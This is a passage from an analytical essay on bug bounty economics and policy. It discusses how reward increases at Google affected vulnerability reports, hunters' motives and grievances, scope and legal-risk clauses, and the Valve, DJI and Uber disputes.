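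A temporary bonus is harder to judge than a permanent increase, because hunters can change when they report. Suppose a program that normally receives ten reports a month offers a bonus and gets 25, then only four in each of the next two months. The three-month total is 33, just three more than usual, even though the first month alone had 15 extra. If the company offers a bonus every spring, some hunters will learn to hold back what they find in winter.

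Invited events have the same weakness as evidence. Google's four events in 2025 produced many reports, but hunters might have sent some of them through the ordinary program later if the events hadn't happened. An event probably adds more when it gives hunters something they couldn't get at home, such as unreleased products or the chance to question the engineers. Google could estimate how much each event added by comparing the finds of invited hunters with those of equally productive hunters it didn't invite, in the months before and after the event.

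Sridhar and Ng report that Google has also tried to keep good hunters more directly, by paying established ones a retainer for taking part regularly and bonuses for what they find. The retainer pays hunters for some of the time they spend on unsuccessful searches, so they have less reason to leave once the easy flaws are gone. It also moves part of the risk of finding nothing back to the company.

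Smaller companies may not be able to afford this. Mårten Mickos, HackerOne's chief executive at the time, told Sridhar and Ng that hunters need at least two or three years to build a strong reputation, so companies with less money could rely on hunters who were still building theirs. HackerOne was also trying to match hunters to programs by skill and to train new hunters.

Maillart and colleagues proposed that platforms organise this movement by enrolling new hunters in old programs and helping experienced hunters switch programs. They also advised managers to plan for the early rush of reports. Staff who will handle 30 reports in the first week need to be ready before launch, but money for attracting new hunters is probably more useful several months later.

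Their findings make rotation plausible, since each hunter's returns in a program diminish and a newcomer brings different skills. But they did not test the proposal. A platform could test it by choosing 50 of 100 ageing programs at random and inviting the same number of new hunters to each. If those programs received more valid reports than the other 50 over the following year, without a matching drop in reports elsewhere on the platform, rotation would have increased the total amount of searching.

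## What happens when rewards rise

In July 2024 Google permanently raised the top reward in its main bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010, after leaving its rewards almost unchanged since 2013. Wang and colleagues compared the flaws that hunters reported before and after the increase.

The increase was uneven. On Google's most sensitive sites, the maximum reward for a flaw that gave unrestricted access to a database rose from $13,337 to $75,000. Most rewards for low-priority acquisitions stayed the same. If money matters to hunters, they should have moved towards the sensitive products.

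The records cover January 2023 to December 2024 and contain 957 flaws from 487 hunters. (The monthly averages add up to 927, so one of the figures may be a misprint.) Wang and colleagues counted separate vulnerabilities, not reports, and removed duplicates. They also left out flaws found through grants and invited events, where hunters worked on different terms. For comparison, they used two Google programs whose rewards had stayed much the same since 2022, one for product abuse and one for open-source software. In these programs, 199 hunters found 367 flaws.

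### Before and after

Hunters found an average of 35.4 flaws a month in the 18 months before the reward increase and 48.3 a month in the six months from July 2024. The difference is 12.94 flaws a month, or about 37%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 22.0. The number found in the comparison programs rose by about 11%, which could easily be chance. If the number in the main program would also have risen by 11% with the old rewards, the higher rewards explain about nine of the 13 additional flaws a month.

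Comparing averages can make steady growth look like an effect of higher rewards. Suppose a program receives one more flaw each month than the month before and never changes its rewards. Over two years, the last six months will average 12 more flaws a month than the first 18, almost the same difference as at Google.

Wang and colleagues therefore also used a regression discontinuity. This method fits one straight line to the months before the change and another to the months after it, then measures the gap between them at July 2024:

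Y = α + β₀T + β₁D + β₂DT + ε

Y is the number of flaws in a month. T counts the months from July 2024 and is negative before then. D is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards. α is the starting level, β₀ is the old slope, β₁ is the sudden jump, β₂ is the change in slope, and ε is random variation. In the steadily growing program, β₁ and β₂ would both be zero.

The method assumes that the number of flaws would not have jumped in July 2024 without the higher rewards. A large product launch in the same month would break this assumption. Wang and colleagues knew of no major change in 2024 to the products covered or to the rewards of the main competing programs, though they couldn't check every outside program or broker.

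The estimated jump for all flaws together was 10.1 a month, but the interval runs from a fall of 8.0 to a rise of 28.2. The slope seems to have become less steep, but that could also be chance. In a third test, the Chow test, two separate lines fit the data better than one (p = 0.004). Something probably changed around July, but the test can't show what caused it.

One weakness of the method here is that higher rewards might have a large effect that builds up slowly, without a jump, because a serious flaw can take months to find. Six months is also very little data for fitting the second line.

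Google also gave its cloud products their own program in October 2024, with similar rewards, and the main analysis combines the two programs. When Wang and colleagues removed cloud flaws, which had made up about 40% of the total, the overall rise disappeared. Publicity for the cloud program may have caused the rise, or hunters who started looking in July may have begun to find cloud flaws by autumn. A December grant then drew leading hunters away from the rest of the program. The evidence that higher rewards increased the total number of flaws found is therefore weak.

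### The most valuable flaws

The evidence is better for Tier 0, Google's label for its most sensitive targets. After rewards rose in July 2024, hunters found 3.00 more flaws per month in these targets. Together with the change in Tier 0's share of all flaws, this implies about six Tier 0 flaws in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after, a tenfold rise in the monthly rate.

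The estimated jump for Tier 0 was 2.3 flaws a month, and a result that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But Wang and colleagues ran the same test on four overlapping groups of flaws. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result that unusual would be about 11%. The difference in averages is much less likely to arise by chance, and it remained after they removed cloud flaws.

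Google also redrew the product categories in its reward table in July 2024, so some of the rise in Tier 0 could come from reviewers labelling later flaws differently. "High merit", which reviewers give to reports of exceptional quality, doesn't depend on those categories. High-merit reports tripled, from 1.50 to 4.67 a month, though some of that increase may come from hunters writing up their findings more carefully.

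The elasticity of supply is the percentage change in flaws reported divided by the percentage change in reward. High-merit reports rose by 211% while the average payment for them rose by 157%, so the elasticity is 211 ÷ 157 = 1.34.

| Flaws | Per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
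| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

The intervals for high-merit and high-severity flaws overlap, so the true difference between them could be much smaller than it looks. The Tier 0 estimate of 7.24 is imprecise. Its interval runs from 2.20 to 32.44, and two more Tier 0 flaws in the earlier period would have reduced the estimate to about 5.

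All these elasticities are based on the average reward Google paid, which depends on what hunters find as well as the reward table. In the comparison programs, the average payment rose by 76% with no change in the table. Some of the 177% rise in the main program probably came from a more valuable mix of flaws. If so, the reward for a given flaw rose by less than 177%, and the true elasticity for all flaws is higher than 0.21.

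### Veterans and newcomers

Hunters who had already taken part in the program found more Tier 0 flaws and sent more high-merit reports after the increase. They seem to have moved some of their effort to the better-paid work. The share of flaws in Tier 2, the category for ordinary Google products, fell from about 29% to 14%. The total number of flaws rose, but the number in Tier 2 still fell from about ten a month to seven, so some of the gain in sensitive products may have come from hunters shifting their effort away from ordinary ones.

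The number of new hunters each month did not rise after Google raised rewards in July 2024, and most newcomers, before and after the increase, never found a real flaw. But several who joined after the increase were unusually productive in their first six months, and few of them had moved from Google's other programs. They may have come from other companies' programs, in which case part of Google's gain was a loss for those companies. Wang and colleagues had no data on what hunters did outside Google.

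One possible explanation for the pattern is that some hunters are professionals, while others come across a flaw while using a product. The second group needs only enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, so raising a reward from $30,000 to $100,000 doesn't lead them to find more flaws. Professionals choose where to spend months of work, so a higher reward can attract them. This fits the prediction from pricing theory that raising the top rewards will bring in more severe flaws from a small number of skilled people.

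The rise may not have lasted. Total finds kept growing until at least September 2025, but Tier 0 and high-merit finds tapered off later that year, possibly because hunters had already found the more accessible flaws. By then other companies had raised their rewards, Google had added AI products to one of the comparison programs, and many hunters were using AI tools. The main results predate the widespread use of these tools. If AI tools make searching much faster, the same reward may attract a very different amount of it.

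Google employees wrote the study from the company's private records, so outsiders can't check how reviewers judged merit or severity. But the employees published the results that weaken the case for the reward increase, including that the rise disappears when cloud flaws are excluded.

### The cost of one more flaw

Before the increase, Google paid for 1.50 high-merit reports a month at an average of $5,064 each, or about $7,600 a month in total. Afterwards it paid for 4.67 a month at an average of $13,017, or about $60,700 in total. Google therefore spent about $53,100 more a month for 3.17 more reports, or about $16,800 per additional report. This is more than the average reward because Google also paid about $8,000 more for each report it would have received anyway.

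The same calculation gives about $17,100 for each extra high-severity flaw, more than twice the average reward for one. It gives about $11,500 for each extra flaw of any kind, nearly three times the average reward.

Even $16,800 may be too low an estimate of the cost of each extra high-merit report, because Google also paid more for ordinary reports. Its total monthly payments rose by about $148,000, or about $47,000 for each extra high-merit report if those were all it wanted more of.

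These figures also assume that the higher rewards caused the whole increase. If the elasticity for high-merit reports were 0.36, the lower end of its interval, the same rise in rewards would have brought in only about 0.85 more reports a month, at about $27,000 each.

For a small change in the reward R, the cost of one more flaw is roughly

R × (1 + 1/η),

where η is the elasticity. Suppose a program buys 100 flaws a year at $1,000 each and raises the reward by 10%. If η is 0.2, it receives 102 flaws and pays $112,200. The two extra flaws cost $6,100 each, about six times the old reward. With an elasticity of 1.34, an extra flaw would cost less than twice the old reward.

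A vendor can therefore save money by raising rewards only where hunters respond strongly, and Google left many of its lowest rewards unchanged. Whether the extra flaws are worth the money depends on the harm they could do. $47,000 might be cheap for a flaw that exposes millions of accounts, while $6,100 is a lot for one on a minor website.

### Rewards on HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng were the first academics to estimate the elasticity, using HackerOne records. In their regression, valid reports rise by about 0.79 a month for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the average bounty. A program that doubles its average bounty should therefore receive 0.79 × ln 2, or about 0.55, more valid reports a month.

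For the median program, with four valid reports a month, this gives an elasticity of 0.79 ÷ 4, or about 0.2. Other versions of the regression give lower figures, and the published range is 0.1 to 0.2. The model adds the same number of reports to every program, so the elasticity is only about 0.06 for a program with 13 reports a month.

Sridhar and Ng concluded that hunters work largely for experience, reputation or the public good, and that small companies can run useful programs without paying much. That conclusion suits HackerOne, where Ng worked. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) argues from the low estimate that if even large increases in rewards bring in few extra reports, vendors can't use them to make up for platform rules that deter hunters.

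Both conclusions rely heavily on a measure of price that partly reflects what hunters happened to find. For example, suppose a program pays $200 for a minor flaw and $2,000 for a severe one. In one month it receives reports of nine minor flaws and one severe one, so the average bounty is $380. The next month it receives reports of two severe flaws, so the average is $2,000. The reward table hasn't changed, but in the data a higher price appears to bring fewer reports.

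Sridhar and Ng thought they had probably underestimated the elasticity because their data left out severity. Companies may also raise their rewards when reports decline, which would also bias the estimate downward. The result also depends on how they measured price. When they compared each program with itself and used the bounty in dollars instead of its logarithm, an additional $1,000 was associated with about 0.3 more reports a month, which could have been due to chance.

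The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Google's elasticity for all flaws, 0.21, roughly matches the top of the HackerOne range. The high figures at Google apply to small groups of flaws that the HackerOne data can't separate from the rest. HackerOne's program managers also told Sridhar and Ng that beginners care least about price and the best hunters care most, much as Wang and colleagues found.

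The size of the rewards may also matter. The median bounty in the HackerOne data was $367. Doubling it might appeal to someone who looks for bugs in the evenings, but it is unlikely to persuade an expert to spend three months on a small company's website, whereas a reward of $101,010 might.

Google's increase also made its program more attractive relative to others, since no other large program raised its rewards in the same period. If every vendor doubled its rewards at once, hunters would have no new reason to switch programs. Any extra flaws would have to come from people working longer hours or taking up hunting for the first time. An industry-wide increase would therefore probably draw a smaller response than Google's did.

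### More hunters, lower pay

The pandemic gave hunters more free time without a general rise in rewards. In *The Simple Economics of an External Shock*, Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues (2022) studied Bugcrowd during March to May of each year from 2017 to 2021. Their data include private programs and duplicate reports, which public records usually leave out.

In the spring of 2019, a little over a third of valid reports earned money. In 2020, about one in six did. Many people had lost their jobs or were on leave, so the number of active hunters grew quickly, while the number of programs grew only slightly. Most of the additional valid reports were duplicates. In 2021, the share of valid reports that earned money returned to its earlier level.

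Zrahia and colleagues defined the price hunters receive as the average payment per valid report, counting most duplicates as zero. If the first finder gets $1,000 and 36.5% of valid reports earn money, that price is $365. If only 16% earn money, it falls to $160. A summary published by the research network CEPR attributes a 55% fall in the price solely to this drop in the share of reports that are paid. To offset it, a vendor would have had to raise its reward from $1,000 to about $2,280.

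During the pandemic, the supply of hunters grew for a reason other than pay, which raised the number of reports and pushed the price down. The episode therefore can't provide an elasticity of supply comparable to the other two estimates.

Duplicate reports could keep the response to higher rewards small. If a higher reward draws in more hunters, the extra duplicates cancel part of the increase in expected pay. Wang and colleagues counted flaws at Google after removing duplicates, so a large rise in searching could have produced only a small rise in their data.

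Zrahia and colleagues calculated that Bugcrowd's hunters would have sent more than twice as many paid reports in 2020 if enough new programs had opened to keep the share of reports that were paid at its usual level. The estimate assumes the hunters would have been equally productive on the new targets. If it is even roughly right, a platform with idle hunters gains more from new programs than from higher rewards in existing ones.

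HackerOne's figures for the same months differ. According to SC Magazine's *New report suggests the bug bounty business is recession-proof*, new sign-ups from April to June 2020 were 69% higher than a year earlier, and monthly reports were 24% higher. The number of bounties paid rose 29% from the start of 2020, in line with the rise in reports. HackerOne's hunters may have had more new targets, or the company may have counted duplicates differently.

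### Competing with exploit brokers

Even after Google's increase, brokers offer far more for some flaws than the company's top reward. Matching those offers would be expensive for each extra flaw reported. Suppose a vendor pays $100,000 each for 20 reports a year of a kind that a broker would buy for $1 million. If the vendor matches the broker's offer and receives 25 reports, its spending rises from $2 million to $25 million. The five extra flaws cost $4.6 million each, because most of the money goes to people who were already willing to report for $100,000.

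The vendor could limit the $1 million reward to reports that include a reliable, working attack. This would reduce the number of large payments, but hunters would spend months writing attack code that the vendor may not need to fix the flaw, which would stay open in the meantime.

A broker can also respond by raising the price it pays. It needs only one good flaw in a product, whereas the vendor has to keep buying every flaw that people find. The vendor's extra purchases may also eliminate few of the flaws the broker already holds, since few of the secret flaws in Ablon and Bogart's data became public each year.

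For these reasons, a broker's price is more useful as information than as a target. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) recommends that vendors base rewards for severe flaws on the likely cost of a breach and outside signs of what an exploit is worth to an attacker. In its model, the best reward falls as testing before release removes severe flaws, because fewer remain to buy.

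Vendors can also offer things other than cash. In the same model, recognition worth an additional $1,000 to the hunter lets the vendor cut the cash reward by $500. A broker can't easily give public credit for a flaw it wants to keep secret. Despite its problems, the HackerOne estimate suggests that many hunters care about more than the cash.

Another option is to pay for better ways of finding flaws. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* reports from the company's simulation with MIT and Harvard researchers that price alone doesn't control the market for zero-days, and that rewarding tools and techniques for finding vulnerabilities reduced attackers' stock more efficiently. A reward for a single flaw removes that flaw, while a good tool can find many similar ones, including some that a broker already holds. Attackers can also use a published tool, so the vendor needs to run it and fix the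 flaws first.

Nobody has measured how many hunters would switch from a broker or a criminal buyer to a vendor at a given price. Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, has suggested that hunters report more readily to companies whose flaws are hard to sell to criminals. Criminals can easily turn access to a bank account into money, while a stolen social media login is worth little. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies outside the few industries they examined separately. This fits Stamos's suggestion, but financial companies may just have better security.

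A phone or browser vendor could learn more by raising the reward for one kind of flaw that brokers buy, then asking hunters when they found each flaw they report. Any old flaws that arrived with finished attack code would probably have come from people who had been saving them or looking for another buyer. If the higher reward brought in only recent finds from regular hunters, the vendor would mostly be paying the same people more.

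## Disputes over scope, pay and legal risk

A high reward does little to attract hunters who expect a program to reject their reports or threaten to sue them. Payment records show which programs hunters chose but not why, so Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked hunters directly in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023). In 2019, 56 hunters listed everything that affected their choice of program, along with the benefits and difficulties of bounty work and the platform features they found useful. The researchers reduced the answers to 54 factors, which 159 hunters then rated for importance. They also interviewed 24 hunters for an average of 43 minutes each.

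The researchers didn't average the ratings, because the step from "moderately" to "very" important may not equal the step from "very" to "extremely". They looked only at which of two factors a hunter rated higher, and from these comparisons gave every factor a worth, π. The chance that a hunter prefers factor j to factor k is

πⱼ ÷ (πⱼ + πₖ).

Scope had a worth of 0.156 and expected reward had a worth of 0.120, so a hunter would rank scope above expected reward about 57% of the time. Worths are comparable only within a row of this table.

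| Question | Rated highest | Rated lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a program | Scope (0.156), expected reward (0.120), reward table (0.117) | Company's country (0.006), its line of business (0.021) |
| Benefits | Money (0.191), learning (0.170), enjoyment (0.140) | Gifts and other non-cash rewards (0.013), reputation (0.048) |
| Difficulties | Slow or missing replies (0.130), disappointing decisions (0.120), unclear scope (0.082) | Language problems (0.014), legal threats (0.028) |
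| Platform features | Easy payment (0.156), easy reporting (0.142), viewing published reports (0.137) | Triage by the platform (0.023), reputation system (0.043) |

Hunters value a wide scope partly because it gives them more chances to earn money, and money itself appears twice in the same row. Scope's first place therefore doesn't mean that hunters care more about it than about pay.

The low rating for reputation is more surprising, since Sridhar and Ng had named it among hunters' main motives. The survey supports experience, another motive they named, much more strongly. Reputation still has practical uses. Five interviewees said it brought them invitations to private programs, and nine said that programs don't take unknown hunters seriously.

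Most of the 159 survey responses probably came from among 586 hunters whom the researchers contacted on Twitter because they had published a report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd in early 2020. These hunters had succeeded at least once and were still active. Those who had given up after a legal threat or a run of unpaid duplicate reports were much less likely to be in the sample, so the survey probably understates the problems that drive people away.

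Outsiders also work under different conditions from employees. *Hackers vs. Testers* (Votipka et al., 2018), based on interviews with 15 hackers and 10 in-house testers, found that both groups followed much the same steps, from gathering information about a program to recognising a flaw and reporting it. The hackers had usually seen more kinds of software and flaws, while the testers knew their own product better and could talk to its developers. A tester who disagrees with a developer about a flaw can demonstrate it in person, but a bounty hunter can often communicate only through a web form.

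### Slow replies and disputed decisions

Of the 56 hunters in the first survey by Akgul and colleagues, 30 listed slow or missing replies as a problem and 26 listed decisions they disagreed with. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disputing a program's assessment, usually about whether the flaw counted, how severe it was, whether it was a duplicate or whether they could publish it. Eight thought managers had misunderstood a report, and five suspected companies of cheating. One described programs that asked for more information, fixed the flaw, lowered its severity rating and then stopped answering.

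A hunter usually can't check a company's claim that someone else reported the flaw first. Four interviewees said it helped when the company added them to the original report, even without payment, because they could then see that the report existed. Adding a hunter takes the company very little effort.

Disputes over severity are harder to settle. According to a document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, HackerOne holds that only the customer can properly assess severity, which leaves the hunter with no control over the payment. The customer knows things a hunter doesn't, such as how much data sits behind a page. But it also saves money by choosing a lower rating, and with a reward table like Intel's, lowering the severity score by a tenth of a point can be enough to reduce the reward.

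Hunters can ask the platform to mediate, but it generally can't overrule the company. Eight interviewees viewed mediation negatively and five positively. Those who liked it said mediators could explain a technical point to a manager who had missed it. Four of the critics thought platforms favoured the companies that pay them.

*You've Got Your Nice List of Bugs, Now What?* (Alomar, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 53 people who find or manage vulnerabilities for organisations. It found that organisations often struggle to fix known flaws, and that a lack of trust, communication, money and staff holds back the search for new ones. *Cybersecurity Platformization* (Plantin and Hurel, 2025) uses interviews with 13 bounty managers to examine the coordination work that platforms create for their clients.

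A manager who stops replying may therefore be waiting for a product team that has no time to fix the flaw. The hunter can't tell this apart from a refusal to pay. Interviews are good for finding such explanations, but these samples are too small to show how often each one applies.

Nine of the 24 hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed said hunters were partly to blame for these disputes, and six of those nine mentioned unclear reports. One admitted to sometimes submitting out-of-scope flaws after failing to read the whole scope list.

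### Bounties as insecure work

In *Bounty Everything* (2022), Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens criticised bounty programs as a form of gig work, in which hunters bear risks that an employer would normally carry, including irregular income and unpaid hours. In interviews with Akgul and colleagues, nine hunters spoke of uncertainty about payment, and five said it kept them from hunting full-time. One thought an income of more than $150,000 a year was possible but would want savings to cover the gaps between payments.

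The income figures from the larger survey are low. Of the 115 hunters who gave a figure, 33 earned less than $1,000 a year from bounties, another 57 earned between $1,000 and about $30,000, and only 12 earned $75,000 or more. But more than half of the respondents hunted for ten hours a week or less. At eight hours a week, $15,000 a year works out to about $36 an hour, which is a good wage in many countries, and about two fifths of the respondents lived in South Asia.

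The platforms reply that the work is flexible and can pay very well. Fourteen of the interviewees valued choosing their own hours. HackerOne's *The 2020 Hacker Report* (2020) counts 146 hunters who had earned $100,000, up from 50 a year earlier, and compares possible earnings with an average IT salary of $89,732. The $100,000 appears to be a lifetime total, whereas the salary is for one year, so a hunter who took four years to reach it would have averaged $25,000 a year.

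Four interviewees protected themselves by keeping a full-time job outside bounty work. Hunters with such a job can still pay the rent in a month when they find no flaws. The criticism by Ellis and Stevens applies much more strongly to hunters with no other income, and a survey of mostly part-time hunters provides little evidence of how they fare.

### Scope as an incentive

Hunters choose where to search by comparing what they are likely to earn from each target. If a day spent on a company's main website has a 10% chance of turning up a flaw that pays $2,000, that day is worth $200 on average. A day spent on a forgotten server outside the scope may have a 50% chance of turning up an equally serious flaw, but the hunter would earn nothing for it, even though an attacker would start there.

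Fifteen of the interviewees preferred programs with a larger scope. One wanted to test whether an adversary could reach customer data, and said that adversaries "don't have scopes, they just hit the target". Another complained that pages within the scope kept sending requests to systems outside it, which made the rules hard to follow even for someone trying to.

*The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* (Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) catalogues what 111 HackerOne programs excluded in January 2016. Many left out websites that other companies hosted, customers' own sites, and systems belonging to partners or subsidiaries. This is often reasonable, because a company can't give permission to attack a computer it doesn't own. Programs also excluded kinds of flaw they considered harmless or already understood, such as overloading a site with traffic. These exclusions save triage time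 and reduce the number of hunters who work unpaid.

A company may not update its list of in-scope systems as it grows. Bugcrowd warns of this and recommends either paying for flaws in everything the company owns or running an unpaid disclosure program for systems outside the bounty's scope. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked passwords and keys, argues that dismissing reports as out of scope can leave serious flaws unaddressed. Both companies benefit from wider testing, but hunters describe the same problem. Two hunters interviewed by Akgul and colleagues said they might not report a flaw if they expected an argument about scope, in which case the flaw wouldn't appear even among the company's rejected reports.

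One rejected report concerned Steam, Valve's program for buying and playing computer games. In June 2019 the Russian researcher Vasily Kravets reported a flaw in its Windows version through HackerOne. Steam included a service that ran with the highest privileges and that any user could start. When it started, it gave all users full control over certain entries in the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. A user could replace one of these entries with a link to another privileged service's settings, gain control over them, and make that service run any program. Malicious software running with ordinary rights could therefore take over the computer.

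Kravets said HackerOne first rejected the report because the program excluded attacks that required placing files anywhere on the user's computer. He objected that his attack didn't need this. A second reviewer reproduced the flaw and passed it on, but the program closed the report again in July. HackerOne also told him he couldn't publish it, but he did in August, about seven weeks after his first report. Valve soon released a fix. Another researcher, Matt Nelson, had found the same flaw independently.

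Valve then banned Kravets from its program, and he published a second flaw in Steam. Later that month the company acknowledged that turning him away had been a mistake. It said the exclusion was meant for cases where Steam merely launched malicious software already on the computer, and it changed its rules to include flaws like his.

Valve could reasonably exclude attacks that gave the attacker nothing new. The trouble arose because reviewers applied a broad exclusion to a flaw that did give an attacker more power, and because the ban on publication continued after the program had declined to treat the report as a vulnerability. The second discovery makes it harder to argue that attackers would never have found the flaw. Since programs seldom publish what they reject, outsiders don't know how many other reports were wrongly rejected in this way.

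### Rules and results

Laszka and colleagues also compared the rules with the number of flaws fixed by the 77 programs that had enough history. These programs' rules averaged 481 words and ranged from 72 to 1,744. The 12 programs with rules longer than 750 words fixed an average of 189 flaws a year, compared with 49 for the 13 programs with the shortest rules. The number of fixes didn't rise steadily with length, since programs with rules of 250 to 500 words averaged only 36. Programs whose rules addressed three subjects hunters care about also fixed more flaws.

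| Subject in the rules | Programs that mention it | Flaws fixed per year | Flaws fixed per year, other programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for duplicates | 35 | 117 | 29 |
| Legal action | 17 | 134 | 50 |
| Publication | 38 | 102 | 36 |

Big companies may simply have both longer rules and more flaws, so the researchers ran a regression on 54 programs, controlling for average bounty, program age and the popularity of the company's website. Programs with a clause on duplicates had fixed about 47 more flaws over their whole history than those without one, and programs with a clause on publication had fixed about 60 more. The estimate for legal clauses was 23 more, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 31 fewer to 77 more. The length of the rules no longer made a noticeable difference once the model included the clauses.

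The results don't show that adding a clause attracts hunters. A company that receives hundreds of reports has to decide how to handle duplicates, and it will probably write the decision down. The study counted flaws from each program's entire history but used the rules from January 2016, so some of the reports may have come before the clauses. The regression also has ten explanatory variables for only 54 programs. A better test would follow the same programs before and after they changed their rules, preferably in different months.

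Clear rules are useful even if they don't bring in more reports. The rules averaged 39.6 on a standard readability scale where 100 is very easy, which suggests that readers needed some college education. Many hunters also read them in a second language. Laszka and colleagues noticed that HackerOne's general guidelines told hunters to review a program's policy before submitting a report, but by then a hunter may already have run a forbidden test.

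### Terms that left hunters exposed

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets the owner sue. Whether a hunter has broken this law can depend on what the company's bounty terms permit. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) also restricts bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted software.

The legal scholar Amit Elazari read hundreds of bug bounty terms and concluded in *The Law and Economics of Bug Bounties* (2018) that most described the technical scope clearly but neglected legal permission. The terms of several large programs, including those of Google, Twitter and Yahoo, required hunters to comply with all applicable laws. This doesn't protect hunters if the company hasn't authorised the access, because the test may then be illegal even if they follow all the other rules.

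Some companies set contradictory terms, inviting people to look for flaws but treating any report as acceptance of their ordinary user licence. The licence of the antivirus maker AVG prohibited reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code) and any attempt to get around its protections. A hunter could hardly test the product without doing one or the other. Reporting a flaw under such terms would therefore bind the hunter to the licence and give the company evidence that the hunter had broken it.

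Elazari (2018), in *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy*, argued that companies and platforms offer bug bounty contracts on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and often shift legal risk onto hunters. She still considered bounties a step forward, because legislators and courts had left the rules for well-meaning hackers unclear.

The remedy Elazari recommended builds on a framework that the US Department of Justice published in 2017. The company promises not to sue or complain to the police over accidental, good-faith violations, and declares that testing under the policy counts as authorised access. If someone else takes legal action against the hunter, the company makes it known that the hunter followed the rules. Elazari added protection under the DMCA and a clause that gives the bounty terms priority over the user licence. In *#legalbugbounty*, she proposed standard wording for all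 programs, so that hunters wouldn't have to study a new contract each time.

Such terms were rare when the market was young. In the data collected by Laszka and colleagues, only 17 programs had any clause on legal action. (The paper gives the total as 77 programs in one place and 111 in another, so the share was either 22% or 15%.)

Survey results differ on how much legal risk deters researchers. Elazari cites a 2015 US government survey of 414 researchers, in which 60% gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. In *The 2020 Hacker Report*, nearly two thirds of hunters had found a flaw and not reported it, and 38% blamed threatening legal language on the organisation's website. But the hunters surveyed by Akgul and colleagues rated legal threats as the second least important difficulty.

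HackerOne's question covered flaws in any organisation, including those that had never invited reports, whereas Akgul and colleagues asked about bounty work. Many hunters also avoid legal risk by choosing where to work. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees called programs without a safe harbor risky, and six wouldn't consider them. Hunters who work only where a safe harbor exists can therefore rate legal threats as a minor problem.

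### DJI and the right to publish

The drone maker DJI announced a bounty of up to $30,000 in August 2017, before publishing full terms. Kevin Finisterre, an American researcher, found that DJI's developers had left private encryption keys and passwords for its cloud storage in public code. The storage held customers' flight logs and identity documents. Finisterre said that DJI had confirmed, when he asked, that its servers were in scope.

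DJI told Finisterre that he had earned the top reward, $30,000, and then sent him an agreement to sign. He thought the agreement would restrict what he could say without protecting him from a lawsuit. DJI also sent him a letter that demanded he delete the data he had obtained and raised the possibility of a claim under the CFAA. In November he turned down the money and published his account of the dispute. DJI replied that it asked researchers to accept standard terms to protect confidential data and give it time to fix a flaw before publication.

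The timing of the negotiation weakened both sides. Finisterre had already done the testing, so he needed legal protection for something he couldn't undo, and DJI had already revealed how much it valued the report. If DJI had published its terms with the offer in August, Finisterre could have read them before testing and decided not to take part. DJI later adopted much of the protection he had lacked. The terms that Elazari reproduces authorise hunters' access under the CFAA, waive claims under the DMCA and promise support if a third party takes action against them.

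DJI had a good reason to want silence while the flaw was open. If a hunter publishes before a fix exists, attackers learn how to break the product and its users can do little to protect themselves. Even after a fix, a vendor may want more time because users are slow to update, a problem that worried Rescorla.

These reasons justify delaying publication, but not banning it permanently. A clause that expires when most users have the fix, or after a fixed period if the vendor does nothing, gives customers almost all the protection of a permanent ban. A permanent ban also lets a vendor postpone the repair indefinitely without public criticism. At the time of the study by Laszka and colleagues, HackerOne's general guidelines allowed hunters to publish 180 days after a report, though individual programs could override this rule.

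Keeping reports secret also makes hunters less skilled. Eighteen of the 24 interviewees said they learned from published reports, and ten used them to judge how a program treats people. Four said a published method could work against other companies too. That helps hunters find the same mistake elsewhere, but attackers can also read the reports, so a vendor may fairly ask a hunter to leave out the working attack code.

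Private programs can keep more from the public, including their own existence. Critics object when a company runs one without any public channel for reports, because an uninvited person who finds a flaw has nowhere safe to send it. Alex Rice, a founder of HackerOne, defended the practice to CSO. He said some customers have legal, regulatory and political obstacles to opening a public channel, and a small private program lets them start building relationships with hunters. That is a reasonable way to begin if the company later opens a public channel.

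### Uber's $100,000 payment

In November 2016 two men told Uber that they had obtained its data and demanded a large payment. They had downloaded records of about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers, from the company's cloud storage. Uber paid them $100,000 through its HackerOne program, where the usual maximum was $10,000, and had them sign confidentiality agreements that falsely stated the men had not taken or stored any data.

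At the time, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Uber's security because of an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, had testified to the commission days before he learned of the new theft. Uber told neither the commission nor the people whose data the men had taken. A new chief executive made the theft public in November 2017. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony, and a judge later sentenced him to three years of probation.

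Uber's confidentiality agreements concealed a data theft, unlike a clause that only delays publication until a flaw is fixed. Uber could fix the flaw quickly, but that didn't return the data. Riders and drivers needed to know about the theft so they could watch for fraud, and each month of silence made that harder.

The men's behaviour also differed from good-faith testing in ways unrelated to their manners. A hunter who reaches a database under a program's rules should take only enough data to prove the flaw, keep none of it and report the flaw without demanding payment for silence. HackerOne told the Senate Commerce Committee that immature researchers sometimes ask for money in a threatening way and that mediation can often calm them down. Copying 57 million people's records is therefore very strong evidence of extortion, much stronger than a rude request for a bounty.

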